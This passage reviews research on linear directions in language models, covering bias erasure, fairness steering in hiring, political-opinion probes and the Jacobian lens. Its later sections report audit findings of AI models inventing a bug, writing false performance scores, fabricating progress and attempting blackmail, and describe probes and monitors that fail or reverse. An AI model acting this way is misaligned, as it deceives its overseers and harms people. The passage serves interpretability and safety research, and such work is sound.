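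*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argued that such methods mostly hide the bias. Gonen and Goldberg tested two methods and could still recover the bias from the distances between the supposedly neutral words. Suppose the first coordinate is the gender direction, *nurse* is (−1, −2), *receptionist* is (−1, −2.2) and *engineer* is (1, 2). Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves *nurse* close to *receptionist* and far from *engineer*, so anyone who knows the stereotype for a few words can guess it for the rest. A direction derived from *she* and *he* misses the second coordinate if the two pronouns don't differ along it.

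### Removing the directions that vary with an attribute

Shao and colleagues use labelled examples to find the directions that vary most with the attribute. Let x be the representation of a text and z a vector that encodes the author's group. Their method, spectral attribute removal, has three steps:

1. Compute the matrix Ω, the average of xzᵀ over the examples.
2. Find the singular value decomposition of Ω.
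3. Delete the components of x along the k leading left singular vectors.

Unlike the four matrices in the earlier table, this one contains the covariance between representations and labels. If x and z have a mean of zero and there are two groups, every column of Ω is a multiple of the difference between the group means. Ω then has only one nonzero singular value, and its leading direction is the mean-difference direction, so the spectral method and the simple average agree exactly.

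The results on word embeddings were different. Shao and colleagues labelled 15,000 words as male or female by their position between *he* and *she*, so, as expected, a linear classifier could predict the labels perfectly. It still predicted them perfectly after they removed the leading direction, but its accuracy fell to 50.2 per cent, about chance, when they removed two directions.

The most likely explanation is that they didn't subtract the means. In that case, the columns of Ω are proportional to the two group means. If these means are, for example, (5, 1) and (5, −1), the leading direction is (1, 0), which both groups share, and the second direction, (0, 1), represents gender. So the leading direction of a matrix may not represent the concept, even if the matrix contains the labels. Nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender after 30 directions were removed.

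Shao and colleagues also tested whether removal narrows the gaps between two groups in a classifier's decisions. The classifier judged whether tweets were positive or negative, and the groups were writers of African American English and of Standard American English, identified by the demographics of their neighbourhoods. They varied how strongly group was correlated with sentiment in the training data. At the strongest correlation, 80 per cent of the positive tweets came from the first group and 80 per cent of the negative ones from the second.

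The comparison method is from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). It repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and removes the direction the classifier uses, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

| Skew of the training data (per cent) | Gap in true-positive rates before (points) | One direction removed | Two directions removed | Repeated removal |
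|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| 60 | 22 | 22 | 9 | 19 |
| 70 | 31 | 31 | 11 | 26 |
| 80 | 40 | 36 | 18 | 1 |

In the skewed data, removing two directions considerably narrowed the gap between the two groups and did not change the classifier's accuracy, which was between 72 and 76 per cent. Removing directions repeatedly almost closed the largest gap, but accuracy fell from 72 to 52 per cent. A classifier that guesses at random also treats both groups alike, so a small gap is not good evidence of fairness unless the accuracy is also known.

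Removing only the leading direction did almost nothing, and it could widen the gap. When Shao and colleagues used group labels for 5,000 tweets instead of 100,000, removing one direction from the balanced data raised the gap from 14 to 41 points, while removing two lowered it to 11. In another test, a classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies. With text representations from BERT, an older language model, removing two directions reduced the combined gender gap across 28 professions from 21 to 9 points and lowered accuracy from 80 to 78 per cent.

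These results may be too optimistic for chat models. Shao and colleagues trained a new classifier after each edit because the original one often performs poorly on edited representations. In a language model, the layers after an edited hidden state act like the original classifier, since they process the edited state without retraining.

### What LEACE guarantees

Suppose the mean hidden states for men and women differ by (2, 1), and the model's decision score is the sum of the two coordinates. The average scores then differ by 3. Erasing the mean-difference direction reduces the difference in means to (0, 0) and removes the gap in scores. If hidden states overall vary most along the first axis, that axis is the first principal component, and erasing it instead would leave a difference of (0, 1) and a gap of 1.

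Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a concept is linearly erased if, and only if, the groups have the same mean hidden state. No linear predictor can then do better than giving everyone the same score. A linear score's average over a group equals the score of the group's mean, so groups with equal means have equal average scores. Under convex losses, which include the usual ways of penalising errors, varying the scores around that average can't reduce the expected loss.

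Equalising the means can also damage the rest of the decision. Suppose better qualifications move an applicant's hidden state by (1, 1), which adds 2 to the score. Subtracting the component along (2, 1) reduces this shift to (−0.2, 0.4), which adds only 0.2. Luo and colleagues criticise such perpendicular projections for damaging other concepts.

An oblique projection can avoid the damage by subtracting (x₁ − x₂) times the vector (2, 1) from each state (x₁, x₂). This removes the group difference (2, 1), for which x₁ − x₂ is 1, and leaves the qualification vector (1, 1) unchanged, because there x₁ − x₂ is 0. The average gap is then zero, and better qualifications still add 2 to the score.

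LEACE is also an oblique projection in general. Among all linear edits that equalise the means, including those that add a constant, it changes the hidden states least in average squared distance. For an attribute with two values, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where δ is the difference between the group means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states. The edit moves each state along δ, by an amount that takes into account how much the states vary in each direction. But LEACE doesn't know which information the decision needs, so it may remove some of the effect of qualifications. Belrose and colleagues point out that spectral attribute removal also equalises the means with suitable settings.

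The guarantee is exact for the examples used to compute the edit, but not for new ones. Belrose and colleagues describe the result as statistical parity for linear classifiers, but the edit equalises the groups' average scores, and the model can still accept the groups at different rates. If three men score 0, 0 and 3 and three women score 1, 1 and 1, both averages are 1. With a cut-off of 2, the model accepts one man and no women, and with a cut-off of 0.5, it accepts one man and all three women.

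### How a gap can return

The many nonlinear layers that follow the edit in a language model can find differences that no linear predictor can. Suppose that after erasure one coordinate is always 0 for men and is 1 or −1 equally often for women, so both groups have a mean of 0. A layer that computes the coordinate's absolute value gives 0 for every man and 1 for every woman, which makes the means different again.

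Attention can copy an erased attribute back from other tokens. Suppose someone erases gender only at the last token of a résumé, but the token for the applicant's name still carries the difference (2, 1). If the next layer adds a quarter of that token's state to the last token, the difference there becomes (0.5, 0.25) and the gap in the decision score is 0.75. The model can also infer gender from other details, such as membership of a women's society.

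Linear differences can reappear between layers, so Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer in sequence, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. This removes the differences that reappear, but it gives no guarantee about what a nonlinear layer can do before the next edit.

### Spectral editing towards unbiased answers

In *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, Qiu and colleagues (2024) push a model towards truthful or unbiased answers instead of removing a protected attribute. They record neutral hidden states and the hidden states for good and bad answers. They then compute one covariance matrix between the neutral and good states and another between the neutral and bad states.

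The edit keeps the leading singular directions of the neutral–good matrix and discards those of the neutral–bad matrix. At run time, the method applies both projections to each hidden state, combines the results and rescales them. The setting that worked best for truthfulness retained 99.8 per cent of the covariance with good answers, so the edit keeps a large part of the space. Much of what neutral and good states share is presumably the subject of the question, so the leading direction alone does not necessarily represent truth or fairness.

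The gains in truthfulness were small. On TruthfulQA, the share of questions for which Llama 2 7B chat assigned the highest probability to the best answer rose from 37.0 to 39.4 per cent. The gain was 0.3 points in the 13B version and 0.1 points in the 70B version. The 7B model did worse with only one of the two projections than with no edit.

Qiu and colleagues measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. They used the version where a short passage gives enough information to answer, so "unknown" is never correct. The table compares Llama 2 7B chat with examples in the prompt, the linear edit, and a nonlinear edit that transforms the hidden states, projects them, and then approximately reverses the transformation.

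| Measure (per cent) | Examples in the prompt | Linear edit | Nonlinear edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 43.0 | 43.8 | 56.2 |
| "Unknown" answers | 19.6 | 18.5 | 8.1 |
| Bias score, for answers other than "unknown" | 5.8 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Stereotyped answers when the correct answer contradicts the stereotype | 52.0 | 51.9 | 42.6 |

The linear edit had little effect, and the bias score rose slightly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the activations for biased and unbiased answers are hard to separate linearly. This is a problem for the assumption that harmful biases lie along directions, at least for the broad mixture of biases in BBQ, which covers age, disability, religion and eight other categories.

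The nonlinear edit worked much better than the linear edit but reduced the model's accuracy more. Accuracy fell from 57.8 to 51.9 per cent on a test of common sense, from 22.8 to 14.9 per cent on factual questions, and from 46.5 to 45.3 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The linear edit changed none of these scores by more than about 0.1 points.

Some of the improvement on BBQ may also come from better reading comprehension. Llama 2 7B chat answered fewer than half the questions correctly even though the passages contained the answers. Mistral 7B, which already answered 94.6 per cent correctly, improved by only 1.1 points. When the correct answer contradicts a stereotype, a model with better reading comprehension will give fewer stereotyped answers even if it is no less biased.

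The effects also differed between groups, which an average can hide. Qiu and colleagues tested the same edits on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to a less stereotypical counterpart. The nonlinear edit reduced the average from 64.2 to 58.0 per cent, but the figure for age rose from 75.8 to 78.0 per cent. The edit overcorrected for race, where the figure fell from 53.2 to 45.5 per cent, so the model now favoured the less stereotypical sentence in slightly more than half of the pairs.

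### Hiring decisions

The best evidence that editing directions can make decisions more equal comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked models whether to interview applicants for information technology jobs. They used real résumés but changed the names and pronouns to suggest a black or white man or woman. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions not to discriminate.

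With simple prompts, these instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of black and female applicants. In Mistral Small 24B, a description of Meta raised the racial gap from 2 to 11 points. Removing the passages about diversity from that description made little difference in the three commercial models they tested.

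The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronoun changed, yet its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

To reduce the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of four open models. They computed mean-difference directions for race and gender from a separate set of artificial decision scenarios, and divided each entry by its standard deviation so that highly variable entries would count for less. If u is the resulting unit vector and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections, the edit for one attribute is

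h ← h − (h·u − b)u

For example, if the average projections are 51 for men and 49 for women, the midpoint edit sets every hidden state's projection to 50. Setting it to zero would also remove the difference, but would move every state by about 50 units instead of one or two. In preliminary tests, setting the projections to zero severely damaged the Gemma 3 models. Karvonen and Marks applied the midpoint edit at every token and every layer, so attention has less opportunity to restore the attribute from an unedited name.

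The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was affiliation with a college, such as historically black Howard or mostly white Georgetown. The directions came from artificial scenarios rather than résumés or colleges, so these results are good evidence that the directions represent more than the features of one prompt.

This result contrasts with the conceptor experiments, in which prompting beat every form of steering. It also goes further than Nguyen and Tan (2025), who had erased a trained subspace for race from two smaller models. According to Karvonen and Marks, that edit removed about half the bias and transferred poorly between prompt templates.

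The next table gives the cost in general knowledge and the change in how many applicants the models accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before and after (per cent) | Acceptance rate before and after (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 / 79.8 | 39.7 / 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7 / 75.2 | 79.6 / 79.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3 / 76.2 | 83.1 / 86.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2 / 69.5 | 53.5 / 67.0 |

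The loss of knowledge was small except in Gemma 3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but that can't explain all of Gemma's 13.5-point increase. Suppose the racial gap and the gender gap are both 12 points and add up. Raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would then increase the average by only 12 points. The edit must also have made the model more lenient. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

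The edit generally doesn't meet the condition for linear erasure either. If the group means differ by (2, 1) and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, the rescaled direction is proportional to (1, 1). Removing the component along it leaves a difference of (0.5, −0.5), so a linear probe could still identify the group. But a decision score that adds the two coordinates would have the same mean for both groups. Making the attribute unreadable to a linear probe is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal decisions.

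Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders, and their prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions. They measured the net gap rather than the share of decisions that depended on the name. Their success doesn't support principal directions in particular, because they used rescaled mean differences and recomputed them at every layer. Nobody in these studies tested whether editing the spectral principal path of Tian and colleagues makes decisions fairer.

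### Equal treatment and other conceptions of fairness

The edit in the hiring study removed an advantage that the models had given to black and female applicants. People who think fairness means ignoring race and gender will see this as an improvement, but those who think employers should compensate for past disadvantages may not. One of the four instructions explicitly ruled out discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups, so equal treatment was already the study's standard of fairness.

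These conceptions can also conflict mathematically. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a sensitive attribute is statistically associated with the task, a representation can't hide the attribute from linear predictors both overall and among people with the same task label, unless the representation also loses all linear information about the task. The paper is concerned with privacy, but its result applies directly to hiring if the task label is whether an applicant is qualified.

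The proof is short. Suppose qualified men and qualified women have the same mean state, m₁, and unqualified men and women have the same mean state, m₀. If 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women are qualified, the overall means are

0.6m₁ + 0.4m₀ for men and 0.4m₁ + 0.6m₀ for women

The difference is 0.2(m₁ − m₀). It is zero only if m₁ equals m₀, in which case a linear predictor can't distinguish qualified people from unqualified ones.

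For example, let q be 5 for qualified applicants and 0 for others, and let g be 1 for men and 0 for women. The mean of (q, g) is (3, 1) across all men and (2, 0) across all women, a difference of (1, 1). Erasing this direction leaves only the information in q − g, while erasing g alone leaves q.

| Applicants | Score q − g | Score q |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 4 | 5 |
| Qualified women | 5 | 5 |
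| Unqualified men | −1 | 0 |
| Unqualified women | 0 | 0 |
| Average for all men | 2 | 3 |
| Average for all women | 2 | 2 |

Erasing the overall difference gives men and women the same average score, but qualified women then score higher than qualified men. With a cut-off of 4.5, the model would accept only women. Erasing g instead makes the model treat equally qualified people alike, but men score higher on average and the model accepts more of them. A developer who applies LEACE without considering the task chooses the first result, perhaps without realising it.

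He and colleagues found the same conflict in practice when they applied LEACE to representations of faces from four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes. In every model, information about the sensitive attribute remained among images with the same task label. The stronger the association between the attributes, the more the overall test and the test within task labels disagreed. On chest X-rays, a linear classifier lost accuracy after ordinary LEACE, but recovered most of it with a modified version that removes only the differences within each label. These experiments don't show how large the conflict is in language models, but the theorem holds for any vectors.

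A defender of equal treatment can reply that removing a model's hidden preference doesn't prevent an employer from pursuing other conceptions of fairness. An employer who wants to hire more women can adopt an explicit rule, which applicants and courts can examine. A preference inside a model is harder to examine, and in the hiring study it appeared or disappeared depending on details such as the description of the company. Paired résumés also test equal treatment directly, whereas measuring equal opportunity requires a reliable judgement of who is qualified.

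This reply is convincing when race or gender is irrelevant to the decision and qualifications are recorded fairly, but it is weaker when the records reflect discrimination. If an employer's past performance ratings undervalued women, a model that accurately predicts those ratings will also undervalue women, even if it ignores gender.

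## Whether a named direction makes a model transparent

A model's own account can leave out what mattered, as Claude 4 Sonnet's did in the hiring study, so it is tempting to look for a better explanation in the activations. Suppose a researcher finds a direction, names it "gender" and reports an applicant's score on it. The score helps to explain the decision only if the direction meets four requirements:

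1. Its label fits inputs unlike the ones that produced it.
2. The model uses it to compute the output.
3. A given score means the same thing in every context where people rely on it.
4. Someone has measured how much of the behaviour it leaves unexplained.

A large spectral gap or a high cosine between layers is little help with any of them.

| Requirement | How to test it | What a gap or a cosine between layers adds |
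|---|---|---|
| Label | Try new inputs that separate the concept from its correlates | Nothing, since a nuisance such as formality can dominate just as clearly |
| Use | Change the direction and see how the output responds | A high cosine suggests that the direction reaches later layers, but not that they respond to it |
| Constant meaning | Apply the same direction to other prompts and long conversations | A cosine compares layers, not contexts |
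| Unexplained behaviour | Remove the direction and measure how much of the behaviour persists | A gap sets a minimum for how much of the variation between paired inputs the direction misses, but this isn't a share of behaviour |

### Political labels

The labels "left" and "right" often combine several kinds of political opinion. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, give the example of France's National Front, which people usually call far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. A single left–right direction gives such a party one score, which can't be correct for both its economic and social policies.

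Hu and colleagues therefore replaced the single axis with four: equality versus markets, liberty versus authority, progress versus tradition, and a global versus a national outlook. They built a set of about 10,000 statements on 17 topics, pairing left-leaning statements with right-leaning ones on the same topic. They then used three methods to look for a direction for each axis in eight open models with one to eight billion parameters, and tested whether each direction could classify new statements.

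| Method | Average score of the best layers, lowest to highest across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Mean difference | 0.64 to 0.92 |
| First principal component | 0.50 to 0.84 |

The first principal component was the worst of the three in every model, and in the smallest Gemma model it did no better than guessing. A classifier could find political leaning in the activations, but political leaning often wasn't what varied most.

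A classifier trained on the single left–right axis also did well on statements like those in its training data. Its accuracy fell on statements from two political questionnaires, while the classifiers for separate axes stayed accurate. The requirement about labels is meant to catch this kind of failure, which a test on held-out statements from the same source would have missed. A finer label can fail in the same way. "Markets", for example, covers both taxes and trade, and a politician may favour low taxes and high tariffs.

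Hu and colleagues also found that, at layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for a left-leaning concept had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for authority, which they class as right-leaning. At layer 28, the correlation was −0.17. They used the same method at both layers, so the difference must come from what the model does in between, although they credit their method with separating the two concepts.

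A direction can look almost perfectly stable from each layer to the next while its relation to another concept changes substantially, which weakens arguments from stability. If we treat the correlations as cosines, the angle between the two directions grew from 32 to 100 degrees, so at least one of them turned by 34 degrees or more. Spread evenly over 20 layers, a 34-degree turn is only 1.7 degrees per layer, and the cosine between adjacent layers could stay above 0.999.

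### Decoding a concept and using it

Hu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B about the social impact of taxing the rich to provide for the poor, while pushing its hidden states toward the political right. They examined the later layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to hidden states from earlier layers. The leading candidate for the next word became *negative*, but in the last two layers it changed to *subject*, the start of an answer that calls the question subjective. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's stated opinion can differ from its internal one. Whether or not the intermediate state counts as an opinion, a prediction of the answer based on it would have been wrong.

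Researchers usually test whether a model uses a direction by changing it and checking whether the output changes, but this test can wrongly suggest that the model uses the direction. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a direction can combine a part that correlates with the concept but has no effect on the output with a part that normally stays constant but would affect the output if it changed.

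In a small example, a hidden state has three coordinates, and the model chooses the past tense if twice the second coordinate plus the third is positive. Past-tense inputs give (1, 0, 1) and present-tense inputs give (−1, 0, −1). The rule doesn't use the first coordinate, and the second is always zero, so only the third affects the choice.

The direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to unit length, separates the tenses perfectly. If we take the present-tense state (−1, 0, −1) and replace its component along this direction with that of a past-tense state, we get (0, 1, −1). The score rises from −1 to 1, the score of a real past-tense input. The model never computes tense along this direction on ordinary inputs, even though both the probe and the intervention seem to confirm that it does. The intervention worked by setting the second coordinate to 1, a value it never normally takes.

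Nearly every direction found from data contains some part that has no effect on the model's output, so such a part doesn't by itself discredit an explanation. In the example, the way to check the explanation is to transfer each coordinate separately. Transferring the first leaves the score at −1, and transferring the second also changes nothing, because it is zero in both states. If the second coordinate had also varied with tense, transferring it would have changed the score, and the direction would have been an imprecise but real part of the explanation.

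Using a subspace instead of a single direction doesn't remove the problem. Makelov and colleagues point out that adding directions along which the activations hardly vary can turn a misleading direction into a misleading subspace. Ordinary steering raises the same doubt because adding a large vector can also push a hidden state to values it never normally takes. Successful steering shows that a model can respond to a direction, which is enough for control but not for an explanation.

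### Directions defined by the words they make likely

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the effect of a direction instead of the contrast between two sets of inputs. At each layer of a model, they compute how a small change in one hidden state alters the final hidden states at the same token and at later ones. They average the result over many positions in a thousand texts. This gives a matrix J, and for a hidden state h the readout is

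softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

where the rows of W_U are the unembedding vectors γ(y), norm is the model's usual rescaling before the output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The readout is a ranked list of the words that h tends to make the model say, now or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens.

So each word y has its own direction, Jᵀγ(y), at each layer. If the layers in between turn the first axis into the second, a word with the unembedding vector (0, 1) has the direction (1, 0) at the earlier layer. Using the logit lens, which leaves out J, means assuming that directions don't turn. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two methods agree in the last several layers but differ in earlier ones, where the Jacobian lens gives more intelligible words. This is more evidence that directions change a good deal through a network.

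The lens vectors are linear directions, and there are more of them than dimensions, as in superposition. But they aren't principal directions, because the method selects them for their effect on the output, not for the variance along them. Gurnee and colleagues took concept vectors from the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and split each into a combination of up to 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens vectors typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance.

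They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another just before it answered. With all changes scaled to the same size, swapping the lens parts put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainders did so in 5 per cent. For naming a concept, most of the causal effect therefore came from a small part of the representation, which is a reason not to choose directions by their size.

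Outputting a word is a limited way for a model to use a concept, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested concepts that the model needs for its answer but doesn't output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. They measured the hidden state's coordinates along the lens vectors for *spider* and *ant*, swapped the two numbers and left everything else unchanged. This changed the answer from 8 to 6. The swap produced the intended answer on 70 per cent of 50 such prompts in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

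The model seems to have used the animal to find the number, because swapping the intermediate concept (here the animal) took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of 17 per cent of the network's depth. If the vector for *spider* just contained some of the vector for *8*, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The same paper has the clearest case of a concept that is readable but unused. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the vectors for *Spanish* and *French* in the accompanying question. The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected the change of language when they inserted a French sentence. The word *Spanish* was about equally readable in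 all these tasks, and the pattern held across eight passages.

A readout of "Spanish" therefore helps explain how the model does one task but is almost irrelevant to another task on the same passage. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models use these directions for reports and flexible reasoning, but not for routine processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short summary of the work, compares this to the difference between thoughts that people can describe and processes such as adjusting their posture. The analogy is of limited use because Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks will depend on the directions.

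### Scores that change meaning during a conversation

A direction's label can pass a test on short prompts and still be misleading in long ones. Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied directions for factual accuracy, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and paired each with both "Yes" and "No" as answers. A linear classifier learned to distinguish true answers from false ones using the model's hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No".

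Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The factuality classifier then scored false answers as more factual than true ones. A direction for ethics also reversed. The factuality classifier had probably learned which answer the model was expected to give, rather than which was true. The researchers therefore retrained it with opposite-day prompts among the examples, so that it had to find a direction that still separated true answers from false ones when the expected answer was false.

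The improved direction also failed when researchers replayed two conversations, one in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness and another in which it makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. Basic science questions kept roughly the same scores, but on questions about the topic of the conversation, the scores of true and false answers swapped.

Their measure, the margin, is the sum over all questions of the true answer's score minus the false answer's. If a true answer scores 2 and a false one −1, that question contributes 3. If the two scores are swapped, it contributes −3, and a monitor that flags negative scores flags the true answer and passes the false one.

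The conversation also changed the model's own answers. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. So the direction seems to follow what the model would affirm in its current role. When Lampinen and colleagues had the model play two sides in an argument about machine consciousness, the scores rose and fell depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories, including one about a conscious language model, had much less effect.

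A lie detector would be most useful when a conversation has led a model to make false claims, but that is when this direction gives the false claims a high score. Comparing layers wouldn't help, because the reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as a reliable direction for factual accuracy existed, and stayed fairly consistent in later layers. A monitor that averaged scores over many layers would mostly repeat the same mistake.

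Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations, some of them rather strange, and they don't establish that the model uses the direction to choose its answers. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and slight in the 4-billion-parameter version. In a separate experiment, steering sometimes had opposite effects at different points in the same conversation. This evidence doesn't show how often scores reverse in everyday use, but it justifies requiring tests on long conversations before anyone relies on a score in them.

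### Different vectors with similar effects

If two quite different vectors make a model equally polite, that result doesn't show that either one is the model's representation of politeness. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that such pairs always exist. Let J be the Jacobian from one layer to the logits for a given prompt. Adding a vector v at that layer changes the logits by about Jv. If Jv₀ = 0, adding v + v₀ has about the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on the first coordinate, (1, 0) and (1, 5) are equally good steering vectors, although they are 79 degrees apart.

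The algebra is correct, but it requires directions that don't affect the output, and a model with more words in its vocabulary than dimensions in its hidden state may have none. The paper estimates the number of such directions from the variation in activations over 200 prompts, which in Llama 3.1 8B was concentrated in about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 prompts can't reveal more than 200 dimensions. More importantly, a direction along which activations hardly vary may still affect the output when someone changes the activation along it, as the second coordinate did in the tense example.

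The main experiment added a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector for traits such as formality and truthfulness. This changed automatic classifiers' scores for the text only slightly, by about 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen 2.5 3B. But the added vectors had a length of 1, so if the original vector was ten times as long, the addition turned it by less than 6 degrees.

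A further test used perpendicular vectors of the same length as the original, and these changed the logits considerably. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering moved the logits by a distance of 113, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them another 118. Across all ten combinations of model and trait, the extra shift was 54 to 105 per cent of the shift from steering itself.

The paper emphasises that replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length moved the logits even further than adding a vector did. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length is √2 times as large a change as adding one. If the model responded equally to all these directions, the addition would have 0.71 times the effect of the replacement. In Qwen, the five ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73. The added vectors therefore seem to have been about as disruptive as any others of their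 length, which we wouldn't expect if the model ignored their directions.

In another test, the two vectors' effects on truthfulness and agreeableness differed by about 0.7 standard deviations on ordinary prompts. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, although dividing by the standard deviation already allows for noise. These results support the claim that classifiers for a trait can give similar scores to texts from models whose internal states and word probabilities differ a lot, but not the stronger claim that the vectors are interchangeable.

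Even the weaker claim is a problem for explanations. Some of Braun's vectors for the same behaviour were nearly perpendicular but steered about equally well. To choose between such vectors, researchers would have to look beyond the average effect to individual inputs, side effects and the changes that occur without steering.

They would also need to know how much of the behaviour their vector accounts for. Gurnee and colleagues provide a rare measurement. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it to ask for them. It then behaved more honestly even without an interruption. In one test, the model had to report on its progress after an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. In the other, its instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. The researchers repeated both tests on the original and trained models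 after removing the directions for words such as *ethical* and *truth* from each.

| Average dishonesty score (0 to 1) | Invented bug | Order to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the first test, training lowered the score by 0.18, but by only 0.03 with the directions removed, so the directions account for about five-sixths of the improvement. On the second, training lowered the score by 0.33 with the directions and by 0.25 without them, so they account for only about a quarter. "The model became more honest because it represents ethical principles" therefore describes the first result much better than the second, although the words were much the same in both.

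### Directions in developers' audits

The best practical argument for reading directions is that developers have learned things from them that the model's output didn't show. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to several cases from Anthropic's safety tests. One of these appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's report on the model's capabilities and risks. The model had searched for recent interpretability research, and the tester returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model didn't mention these results and instead reported other progress, which it had made up.

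The model's answer didn't mention the results, but the answer alone couldn't show whether the model had missed them or treated them as unreliable. At a token inside the invented text, the top words in the readout included *fake*, *injection* and *fraud*. This suggests that the model had detected an attempt to manipulate it and had not simply missed the results.

The audit of Opus 4.6 before its release found more troubling examples. In one, the model couldn't find a bug in an operating system's kernel, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The readout contained *panic* where the model changed its plan and *fake* at the verb "add", before any such word appeared in the model's text. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and *manipulation* appeared in the readout as it typed the false values.

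These examples only show words that fit what the model was doing. A test on Sonnet 4.5 went further by changing the activations. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. While the model read the emails, the readout included *leverage* and *blackmail*, but also *fake* and *fictional*. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about 30 words that suggest an invented situation, such as *scenario* and *simulation*, and had the model respond 180 times with and without the change.

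| Measure | Unchanged model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| States that the situation is a test | 71 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

An audit of only the unchanged model's behaviour would have found no blackmail. The result suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on recognising a test, which matters for predicting what the model would do outside one. But most of the good behaviour remained, and the model usually refused on ethical grounds. The main comparison also lacks a control that removed an equal number of unrelated directions, so part of the increase in blackmail could come from the disturbance caused by removing any directions.

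Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models (the systems that score answers during training) and to hide this aim. *Reward* and *bias* appeared among the 25 leading words even on prompts unrelated to the aim, such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, or when they applied the logit lens to the model with it. The result is impressive, but Gurnee and colleagues knew what to look for. An auditor who doesn't know the aim has to notice two suspicious words among 25, most of them words like *chat* and *assistant*.

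The readout is also only a list of words, and it doesn't show what each word refers to. In the blackmail test, *fake* was a correct judgement about the situation, while in the kernel test it referred to what the model was about to do and was a sign of deception. Readers can tell these uses apart only from the surrounding text. Just before the model's response in the blackmail test, the readout also included *assassination* and *murder*, but a word on the list isn't necessarily something the model plans to do. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens doesn't show how concepts relate to one another, that it works only for concepts with a single-token name, and that some readouts make no sense to them.

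They also warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might not involve these directions, just as writing Spanish didn't require the direction for *Spanish*. So although a suspicious readout is a good reason to investigate, a clean one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Despite this limitation, these audits are the strongest case for transparency through directions. The audits make little use of spectral analysis, because the lens doesn't rank directions by variance or require them to stay the same across layers.

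### Researchers and the people affected by decisions

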